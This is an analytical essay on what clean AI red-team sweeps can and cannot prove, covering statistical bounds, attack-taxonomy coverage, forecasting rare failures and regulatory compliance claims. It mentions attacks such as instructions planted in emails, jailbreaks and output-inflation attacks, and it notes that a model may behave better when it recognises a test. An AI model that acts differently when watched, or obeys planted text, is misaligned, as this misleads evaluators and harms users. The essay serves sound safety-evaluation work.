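Five cells contain no attack types, but an empty cell is poor evidence that there is nothing to test. One of the five, extracting information through planted text, is among the six covered cells because InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for it. Such attacks clearly exist, so the cell is empty because of how the researchers collected or sorted attacks. They acknowledge a similar problem with another empty cell, disrupting a service through images, audio or video. Their papers describe such attacks, but the researchers had classified them under neighbouring cells.

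Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure to the figure of about 80%. Popular research topics have more attack types, so benchmarks that test those topics score higher when coverage is counted by type. Their objection is fair, and the 81% figure is also generous because it counts every type in a covered cell, although HarmBench tests only five persuasion methods in a cell with 108 types. But counting cells has a weakness too, since a cell with one attack type counts as much as a cell with 125.

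They also report that the share of new attacks has settled at around 18%, and conclude that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy. This figure also needs care, because it divides 1,173 claims of novelty by 6,366 mentions of attacks, and many of those mentions refer to the same few attacks. One well-known attack appears in 376 papers.

Of the 2,521 distinct attacks, 1,133 (45%) were new when a paper in the collection described them. Most of the new attacks fitted a type already on the list. The researchers concluded that none of the other 41 was a new type missing from the taxonomy. However, they had built the taxonomy largely from the same papers, which weakens the evidence that it covers every type of attack.

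No benchmark covers any of the row for disrupting a service. One attack that Iyer and colleagues cite made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as much text while still giving correct answers. None of the six benchmarks would detect this, because they score the content of an answer and not the time or money spent producing it. Such an answer would not fall under any of AILuminate's 12 hazards either. Adding attack styles to a harm taxonomy would not help, because the missing item is an outcome, and testers would need a new way to measure it.

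### Which dimensions are worth adding

Adding a dimension helps most when failure rates differ along it. Disguise, language and access to tools made large differences for some models in the experiments described earlier, so they are better candidates than finer categories of fraud. Combinatorial testing makes adding them practical, and automated search can test each cell more thoroughly.

No calculation within a grid can show that its dimensions are the right ones. Iyer and colleagues call their dimensions "design choices, not natural kinds," and the same applies to a list of attack styles or a set of calibration prompts. A tester who lists only ways for users to phrase a request could cover every pair and triple on the list without testing an instruction hidden in an email. A coverage figure is therefore useful to a reader only if the developer also publishes the list behind it and the number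 of tests in each cell.

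## What a clean sweep says about failures not yet seen

The developer in the earlier example ran 1,200 direct English prompts, 100 in each of 12 harm categories, and found no failures. This all but rules out a failure rate of one in ten on such prompts, because a model with that rate would almost certainly have failed at least once during the sweep. A model that failed on one in a million would almost certainly have passed. A short calculation gives the approximate failure rate above which the sweep would probably have found a failure.

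### The rule of three

Suppose the model fails on a share p of the kind of prompts the developer used. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

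With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% for a single category of 100 tests and 0.25% for the whole sweep of 1,200. Both bounds hold at 95% confidence, so a model with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that also depends on how likely a high rate seemed before the tests.

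The 0.25% bound applies to the average failure rate across the 12 categories, so any one category could be much worse. After a clean sweep, the 12 rates could still add up to as much as about 3 percentage points. That could mean a 3% failure rate on defamation and zero on everything else, or 0.25% in every category. Even a clean sweep of AILuminate's official set, which has 1,000 prompts per hazard, would only bound a single hazard's failure rate at 0.3%.

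Even a 0.25% failure rate would produce 2,500 failures in a million requests. The bound also covers only the failures that the judge catches. The judge in the draft MLCommons jailbreak benchmark passed 17.1% of violating responses. At that miss rate, the bound for the whole sweep would rise from 0.25% to 0.30%.

### Near-duplicate prompts

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the tests are independent. A developer who asks a language model for 100 prompts about bomb-making may get four ideas, each worded 25 ways. If the tested model responds the same way to every wording of an idea, those 100 prompts amount to four tests, and four tests without a failure give an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate.

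Most cases fall somewhere between 100 independent tests and four. Survey statisticians handle them with a correction called the design effect, which Kaur applies to safety tests:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of tests = n ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of prompts in each group of near-duplicates, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. The table applies this to the 1,200-prompt sweep with groups of 25.

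| Correlation ρ | Effective tests per category | Bound for one category | Effective tests overall | Bound for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 10% | 353 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 32% | 92 | 3% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% | 48 | 6% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the bounds. Kaur points out that using an effective number of tests is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. Under either method, a positive correlation makes a clean result weaker evidence.

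The correlation is probably below 1, because small changes in wording can greatly affect whether a model answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to disguise them. The worst rewording of a request about spreading xenophobia raised Qwen2.5-7B's chance of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that a model may answer a template safely with one filling and unsafely with another.

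However, a developer with a clean sweep cannot calculate ρ from the results, because there are no failures whose grouping could show how closely near-duplicates agree. The developer would have to use an estimate from a model that fails more often, or assume a high value.

### One reply per prompt

A model that passes a prompt once may fail it on another try. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. They first took the single reply built from the model's most likely next words, then randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply.

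| Model | Single reply (%) | 10,000 replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Some of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes, which add up over repeated tries as they do in automated search. But the low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of Olmo's acceptable replies.

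The rule of three still holds. If each test draws one random reply, the rule bounds the chance that a random reply to a random prompt is harmful. It does not measure how many prompts would eventually produce a harmful reply, which matters when users can ask for another reply to the same prompt. If the tester always takes the most likely words while the product picks words at random, the bound does not apply to the product.

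*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sampled 100 replies to each of 90 prompts. It found that models with similar category scores could differ about tenfold in expected failures at deployment scale, though the ratio depended on what counted as a failure.

Reports need to state whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that drew a harmful response, at between 0.33% and 3.09%, but not the share of responses that were harmful.

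### When use differs from the tests

All these bounds apply to the test distribution, the population from which the tester in effect drew the prompts. They may be uninformative about actual use, as a simple counterexample from Kaur shows. Suppose a model fails on every input in some region A and on no others, and that A contains almost none of the test prompts but nearly all the inputs from actual use.

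Suppose A contains one in a million test prompts and 99% of what users type. The 1,200 tests would have a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. The 0.25% bound would be correct for the test prompts, where the true failure rate is 0.0001%, but the model would fail on 99% of users' prompts.

Any developer would notice a product that bad, but milder versions are easy to imagine. If a tenth of the harmful requests from users were disguised, and the model failed on 30% of those, it would fail on at least 3% of all harmful requests, which is 12 times the bound from a sweep of plain requests.

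To apply the bound to actual use, a developer needs an assumption about how requests in use compare with those in the tests. One possible assumption is that no kind of request is more than c times as common in use as in the tests. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the rate in the tests, so with c at 4, a bound of 0.25% becomes 1%. The sweep included no planted text, so no value of c is large enough to cover it.

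Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions people had typed to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the test sets had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to each other, depending on the method, and about 0.06 to the real questions. This is weak evidence against the test sets, since their designers wanted prompts unlike ordinary questions. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

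### How many tests a category needs

The rule of three gives a bound for any number of tests, but the bound may be too loose to change anyone's mind. Kaur therefore asks how many clean tests it takes to shift belief from a worse failure rate, p, to a better one, r × p, where r is less than 1. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the worse rate by:

Λ = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]ⁿ

If the reader wants those odds to fall to a fraction τ of what they were, the number of tests must be:

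n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ ÷ [p × (1 − r)]

The table gives the results when the better rate is half the worse one.

| Worse failure rate | Tests to halve the odds | Tests to cut them tenfold | Tests to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The developer's 100 clean prompts in a category are fewer than the smallest number here. Someone who initially thought the failure rate was equally likely to be 1% or 0.5% would still give 1% a 38% chance after seeing those 100 clean results.

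How far the odds need to fall depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, τ should be 0.01, the value in the last column.

Turning the formula around gives the lowest failure rate about which a test set can say anything useful. If N is the largest number of tests anyone can afford, that rate is:

p_min ≈ −ln τ ÷ [N × (1 − r)]

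With 100,000 tests, r at 0.5 and the modest aim of halving the odds, p_min is about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence rather than a larger benchmark. Kaur does not claim that any particular category, such as biological weapons, falls below p_min, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

Kaur concludes that, with 520 prompts and a worse rate of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Both results favour the better rate and so are evidence of safety, because 520 prompts would produce about five harmful outputs at the worse rate and two or three at the better rate. The comparison therefore does not show that a clean result can outweigh evidence of danger.

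Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the example failure rates are assumptions. The boundary also depends on the tests being roughly independent draws at a fixed rate. A skilled attacker who learns from each attempt may find rare failures in far fewer tries than the formula requires, and Kaur calls this the most important open question about the result. The number of tests needed also depends on r. If the alternative to a 1% failure rate were a rate of practically zero, a tenfold cut in the odds would take about 230 tests, half the number in the table.

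### Testing as species discovery

The rule of three depends only on how many tests passed, not on how the model behaved in them. A model might pass by refusing flatly, suggesting a hotline, or giving half an answer with a warning. A tester who keeps seeing new kinds of behaviour should expect more of them.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares software testing to an insect survey in a rainforest. Ecologists cannot catch every insect, but they can estimate how much they have missed from how many species they caught only once. In testing, each input corresponds to an insect and each kind of behaviour to a species. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is:

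chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n tests. If a tester runs 2,000 tests and sees 12 kinds of behaviour once each, the estimate is 12 ÷ 2,000, or 0.6%.

This works because a test picked at random from the 2,000 shows a kind missing from the other 1,999 only if that kind appeared once, which is true of 12 of the tests. The next test is in almost the same position relative to the 2,000 before it, so its chance of showing a new kind is about 12 in 2,000.

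Böhme tried the estimate on a fuzzer, a program that feeds software randomly altered inputs. The target was an image-processing library, and each path through its code counted as a kind of behaviour. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen below 1 in a million.

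The fuzzer had not crashed the library, so the first crash would count as a new kind of behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good-Turing estimate therefore gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error.

For language models, the estimate depends heavily on how the tester sorts behaviour into kinds. If the only kinds are "refused" and "complied", 2,000 refusals give an f₁ of zero, so the estimated chance of seeing anything new is zero. If every difference in wording makes a new kind, and no two of the 2,000 replies are identical, the estimate is 100%. The 0.6% in the example also depends on the list of kinds used.

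The estimate also has a margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on this error, from McAllester and Ortiz, that holds however common or rare the kinds are. With 2,000 tests, the estimate is within 11.4 percentage points of the true value at 95% confidence. The actual error is usually much smaller, but guaranteeing a margin of one point would take about 257,000 tests.

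The estimate applies only to the next test from the same source. Böhme notes that the statistical claims cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate. If a tester switches from plain requests to planted text, or a new attacker uses new methods, the number of kinds of failure seen only once under the old method predicts little about what will happen next.

Even a single tool can change its behaviour as it learns. Ten minutes into one run, a related formula predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the library's statements by minute 15. It reached 83.3%, because it builds on inputs that have reached new code. Böhme's other forecasts from the same run were mostly close, so this kind of learning does not always ruin an estimate, but human red-teamers change their approach much more abruptly.

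*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that appear in a sample, but too few times to judge reliably. This would suit a grid of harm categories and attack styles in which some cells had only one or two tests.

### When to stop looking

Testers often check their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good. An ordinary 95% bound is reliable only if they chose the number of tests beforehand, because each additional check gives it another chance to be wrong. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a bound that stays valid however often testers check their results.

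Their bound is an upper limit on the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen. The method works like a series of bets against the claim that this chance is at least u. The winnings grow with each test that reveals no new kind of failure and shrink with each test that does. Once they are large enough, the tester can reject the claim and try a lower value of u. On records of real sessions with coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing estimate corrected for repeated checking.

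The bound covers only kinds of failure the tester has not yet seen, so failures can still be common when it is small. The method assumes that the developer can fix the kinds already seen or plan for them.

The choice of kinds matters here too. Li and colleagues allow a tester to use a fixed taxonomy. If the kinds were 12 harm categories, finding one failure in each would bring the chance of an unseen kind to zero, even if the model had never been given planted text. They also suggest counting a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not prevent it. This defines kinds more by mechanism than by outcome, so the first failure from planted text would count as new even in a category with many failures.

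### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can also measure how close a model came to failing a test it passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a prompt produces a particular harmful behaviour. A model may pass on two prompts even though this chance is 1 in 10 million for one and 1 in 3,000 for the other. The highest elicitation probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, so extending the pattern gives a forecast of how high they would be among many more prompts.

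The forecast converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each one is. If the line continues, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest prompt | Chance that this prompt succeeds |
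|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A tester with 100 prompts would probably see no failures, but could forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would cause a failure more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts based on 900 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case among 90,000 prompts 86% of the time. Across all the settings they tried in this test, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They assumed that the test prompts and later prompts came from the same population, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

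In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found the method much less reliable on real prompts. They used toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and measured the chance that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such errors can occur when the small sample is missing a rare kind of prompt, because a line fitted to the common kinds cannot predict the scores of the missing one.

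Researchers have proposed training a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But a predictable model can still be dangerous. When the researchers left out a safeguard and did not vary the training samples, the forecast improved even as the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

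Measuring elicitation probabilities takes many replies per prompt. To reduce the number, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, draw replies from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling, and 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

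Their estimates also gave good forecasts for new prompts, but the test was fairly easy. They split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so most of the "new" prompts reworded requests that were also in the evaluation set. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on small models that answer without reasoning first.

Estimates for even rarer events are still unreliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in tiny models with one to four layers. Methods that searched for prompts often found none that produced the target word, so they returned an estimate of zero even though the true probability was known to be higher. An older method that worked on the models' internal activity tended to overestimate.

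Their own method breaks a rare event into steps. For example, five steps with a 1 in 10 chance each give an overall chance of 1 in 100,000. Its estimates were less biased overall but sometimes far too low, and they conclude that someone guarding against catastrophe may prefer the method that overestimates. Their target was a single word, which is much easier to define than a dangerous answer.

### Positive controls

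A clean result is informative only if the tests would have caught a failure. Laboratories check this with a positive control, a sample known to contain what they are looking for. For a language model, the control can be a copy with a planted fault, like the faults software testers seed in programs. The tester then checks whether the same sweep finds the fault in the copy.

Suppose the developer makes two faulty copies of the model. One answers 5% of plain requests for weapons instructions, and the other obeys any instruction hidden in an email. The sweep's 100 weapons prompts have a 99.4% chance of exposing the first fault, but the sweep has no chance of exposing the second. The original model's clean result is therefore strong evidence that it lacks the first fault but no evidence that it lacks the second.

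Kaur shows how to use such results. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure finds harm in an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it reports harm in an acceptable one. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by:

(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

A run here means a whole campaign, so an expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the last, has completed one run. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one clean run cuts the odds to a ninth of what they were. If q₀ is instead 0.85, it cuts them only to two-thirds, because the procedure reports harm at nearly the same rate whichever model it tests. Attack success rates therefore don't show how much a clean run lowers the odds.

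Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models suitable as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests catch the fault. Schwarzer and Niekum's password game comes close to measuring this, although it was not designed to. They knew that the model could leak and which prompts were most likely to make it do so, and they set the share of the most dangerous prompts at 0.32%. A random sample of 44 prompts would include at least one of these about 13% of the time, and a sample of 891 about 94% of the time.

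One test for password leaks scored only the first word or word fragment of each reply. In a check of 8,064 longer replies, a model with 4 billion parameters leaked the password 388 times. The scoring would have missed 170 of those leaks (44%) because they came only later in the reply.

The unsafe versions that Angell and colleagues built could also serve as positive controls for tests of refusal. Checking whether a sweep can catch an assistant that obeys planted text would require a different control, one with that fault.

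A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, so the detection rate from a control is only a guide. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in use. Kaur warns that if the control does not also behave better when tested, its detection rate will make a clean result on the real model look stronger than it is.

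## What a complete sweep supports in a compliance claim

When a developer tells a regulator or customer that it tested a model in every harm category, it may mean only that it ran the tests a rule required, or it may also mean that the model has the property the rule is meant to secure, such as not helping people make weapons.

A developer can prove that it ran a complete sweep by keeping records of the prompts, their categories, the model's responses, the scores and the model version. An auditor can then count the tests. These records are only partial evidence that the model has the required property, because that also depends on how the model behaves in situations the developer did not test. If the developer retrained the model after the sweep, the records describe an earlier version that is no longer in use.

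Whether running the tests is enough for compliance depends on the rule.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as carrying systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet those duties. Its lead drafters assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code.

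Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from broad areas such as public health and fundamental rights, and taking past incidents into account.

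A sweep can therefore cover every category in one taxonomy and still miss risks named in the Code. AILuminate has a hazard for indiscriminate weapons, and its "nonviolent crimes" hazard includes hacking, but none of its 12 hazards corresponds to loss of control or to manipulation on that scale.

The Code requires signatories to test for listed risks and to run open-ended tests "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties." Other requirements concern context and route. The table compares the main requirements with the 1,200-prompt sweep from the earlier example.

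| What the Code requires | What the sweep provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of all four named risks | Prompts about weapons and perhaps hacking |
| Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour | Nothing |
| Testers who can match the skill of likely misusers | Direct requests only |
| Tools and software like those in expected use | Nothing |
| Tests of safeguards under attack, such as jailbreaks | Nothing |
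| Independent external evaluators, with some exceptions | Nothing |
| A record of methods, scores and sample outputs | All of this, if the developer kept it |

Signatories must also show that their results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the tests. They can do this partly by documenting how the test conditions differ from real use. For the sweep, they would have to mention long conversations, other languages and tools among the differences.

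The sweep also measures only whether the model refuses. A model that refuses 100 requests for weapons instructions may still be able to write those instructions for someone who gets past its safeguards. Signatories must therefore compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have done all they can to bring out the model's abilities.

A category sweep can serve as one of the lighter evaluations that the Code requires signatories to run between full assessments. These take place at set points, such as after a certain amount of training. They need not meet the standards in the table, and the Code gives automated evaluations as an example.

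For each relevant evaluation in a full assessment, the developer must send the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples can easily miss rare errors. If the judge scored 10% of the responses wrongly, five samples would include at least one of its mistakes only 41% of the time. The samples are more useful for checking what kind of tests the developer ran. If half the prompts were disguised, the chance of drawing five plain ones would be about 3%, so an official who sees five plain English requests can reasonably suspect that the rest are similar. The AI Office can also ask for more samples.

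The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance with the EU AI Act. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If following the whole Code does not conclusively show that a developer complies, completing a category sweep alone is much weaker evidence.

### NIST's guidance

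In 2024, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile, voluntary guidance that lists 12 risks and suggests ways to manage them. AILuminate also has 12 categories, but the two lists differ. NIST's includes environmental harm and confabulation, in which a model confidently states something false, but has no separate entry for defamation. A claim to have tested "all 12 categories" is ambiguous unless the list is named. NIST also plans to add risks in future revisions, so a sweep that covers the whole list today may not cover the next version.

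In the profile, NIST does not treat a list of risks as a sufficient test plan. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) reports NIST's warning that current testing before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or unlike the conditions of use. NIST's suggestions include red-teaming and field testing (trying the system in realistic conditions).

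In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. The agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that such benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", but recommends them to organisations short of time, expertise or money. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims, state their uncertainty and avoid generalising beyond what the benchmark covers. The claim "Tested safe across all 12 harm categories" is unqualified, states no uncertainty and generalises beyond what was tested.

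A companion report from February 2026, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models that often measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely than current methods. NIST demonstrated them on 22 leading AI models with three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. In August the agency published another draft, AI 200-2, which would help organisations build evaluations for their own purposes rather than rely on what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests."

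NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published advice on automated evaluations in July, but excluded red-teaming and the interpretation of results. The exclusion covers automated tests of whether a model refuses, which is what most category sweeps are. Developers therefore can't use this advice to determine what a clean sweep means.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. The state is the third, after California and New York, to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier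 AI*, 2026).

Under the law, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that includes a summary of its assessment of those risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists these duties alongside rules on auditors' access and on publishing audit results.

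Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, but the auditor is still verifying compliance. If a developer's framework promises 100 tests in each category, an auditor can confirm that the developer ran them without learning how the model handles planted text.

The audit is still valuable, because a developer that skipped the tests or misreported the results would risk exposure. But it may also reward developers for promising less, since one that promises only a plain English sweep is easier to audit, and less likely to fall short, than one that promises to search for unexpected behaviour. Most of AILuminate's hazards, such as defamation, are also far from catastrophic, so most tests in a sweep of that taxonomy would cover harms outside the law's main focus.

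### What MLCommons claims for its grades

MLCommons presents its results more carefully than many of the people who quote them. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes AILuminate as a test of text conversations in English with "a naive or moderately knowledgeable user" who has harmful intentions. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover users who mean no harm.

The same page warns that the tests have only "negative predictive power", so a bad result reveals a problem but a good one does not show that a model is safe. This slightly understates the benchmark's value, because a clean result does put an upper limit on the likely failure rate for prompts of the same kind. In another statement of the benchmark's limitations, MLCommons notes that the prompts are artificial, that the benchmark does not test sustained interactions, and that a good grade does not mean a system is free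 of risk.

Most of the grades compare a system with a reference, which combines the results of the two open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that were safest on the benchmark. A system graded "Good" gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference, and one graded "Very Good" gives less than half as many.

Suppose the reference gives violating responses to 2% of prompts. A system graded "Good" could then have a violation rate anywhere from 1% to 3%. If a later reference had a rate of 1%, a system that stayed at 2% would drop from "Good" to "Fair". A compliance claim that quotes a grade therefore needs to give the benchmark version, and preferably the violation rate too.

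MLCommons also grades bare models separately from systems with filters, and advises customers to look up the grade for the configuration they use. In one set of results, Mistral Large earned "Very Good" with a filter on its output. A company that used the model without the filter could not rely on that grade.

### The case for category lists in regulation

Despite these limits, harm categories help a regulator because anyone can see when a developer has run no tests on self-harm. A rule that instead required developers to test for everything that could go wrong would be very hard to enforce. The EU's requirement for open-ended testing does not specify how much is enough, and the nearest thing to a minimum is its guidance that evaluation teams should usually have at least 20 business days. If a team spends those 20 days exploring and finds nothing unexpected, an official cannot easily tell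 whether the model is well behaved or the team lacked imagination.

A list also gives people a shared vocabulary. When MLCommons launched AILuminate, its president, Peter Mattson, said that companies were adding AI to their products with "no standardized way of evaluating product safety" (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). He also said that the grades should be something "a nonexpert can actually understand" (AIwire, *Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024). A hospital's purchasing department can compare two suppliers' results on specialised advice, but probably not their written accounts of open-ended red-teaming.

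Published lists can also show which systems were left out. MLCommons names systems that met its criteria for inclusion but whose providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit the results. One version of the list named models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA. A customer could ask those providers why they opted out, though opting out does not show that a model is unsafe.

Within a company, a required row in a table can prompt someone to test a harm that nobody had considered. A team that builds a homework assistant, for example, may never have thought about defamation. If its first 100 defamation prompts produce 40 invented scandals about real people, the list has already exposed a problem the team might have missed.

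Categories also allow comparisons between releases, as long as the tests stay the same. Developers often report results by category in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gave scores for categories such as self-harm on two sets of tests. Recent models had scored almost perfectly on the older set, so OpenAI added a harder one with more languages and longer conversations, and planned to stop publishing the older results. Changing the tests was sensible, but it means a lower self-harm score in a later card might reflect harder prompts instead of a worse model. The best time to compare releases is while a developer reports both sets, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

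These are good reasons to require category sweeps even if a clean sweep doesn't prove safety. A regulator can treat the list as a minimum, as the EU does with its four named risks, and also require other kinds of testing.

### Security theatre and the incentive to pass

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) reviews industry examples and research papers and finds that red-teaming exercises often had vague purposes and differed widely in what they tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had and what decisions followed. It concludes that companies and governments verge on "security theatre" when they present red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk. The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised that term for measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them.

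They accept that red-teaming can be useful, including when companies do it privately, and they offer a list of questions for planning and reporting it. By that standard, the 1,200-prompt sweep is useful if the developer uses it to find gaps and reports what was tested, but it becomes theatre if the developer presents it as evidence about planted text, long conversations or anything else the sweep did not cover.

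Rules can push developers to discard the prompts their model fails. Suppose a regulator requires 100 tests in each of 12 categories with no failures, and a model fails on 2% of direct requests. If the developer wrote 1,200 prompts and reported every result, the model would almost certainly fail the requirement. But the developer could run 1,300 prompts, discard the 26 or so that caused failures as "ambiguous", and report 1,200 of the rest. Every number in the report would be accurate, but the result would be worthless as an estimate of the failure rate because the developer chose the prompts after seeing the answers.

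A less cynical developer might train the model on prompts like those in the test, which would also make a pass less informative. Hidden tests, such as MLCommons's confidential prompts, help against both problems, and NIST has launched a programme that evaluates models on data they have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it will begin with models that process images as well as text. But developers who know that every hidden test is a single English message still have no reason to spend money on longer conversations. A regulator could give them some reason to by varying contexts and routes each year without announcing them, though that would make results harder to compare between years.

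### Rewriting the claim

The developer in the running example wants to write "tested safe across all 12 harm categories" in its release documents. "Tested" is accurate, and so is "all 12" once the developer names the taxonomy. The problem is the word "safe", which makes the statement a claim about the model rather than a record of tests.

A version that the evidence supports might read as follows. The dates, the version number and the judge's error rate are invented.

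> From 1 to 4 September 2026, the company tested version 3.2 of its model on 1,200 English prompts, 100 for each of the 12 hazards in version 1.4 of the AILuminate standard. It chose the prompts before testing and did not use them in training. Each prompt asked directly for harmful content, and the model, which had no tools, gave one reply. An automated judge found no violations, but it had missed 10% of the violations in a separate set of responses labelled by experts. Allowing for that miss rate, and assuming the prompts are independent, the violation rate for direct requests of this kind is below 0.28% on average and below 3.3% for any single hazard, at 95% confidence. The company did not test disguised requests, planted text, ordinary tasks that go wrong, longer conversations, other languages or use with tools.

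The two limits are slightly higher than the 0.25% and 3% calculated earlier because they allow for violations the judge would miss.

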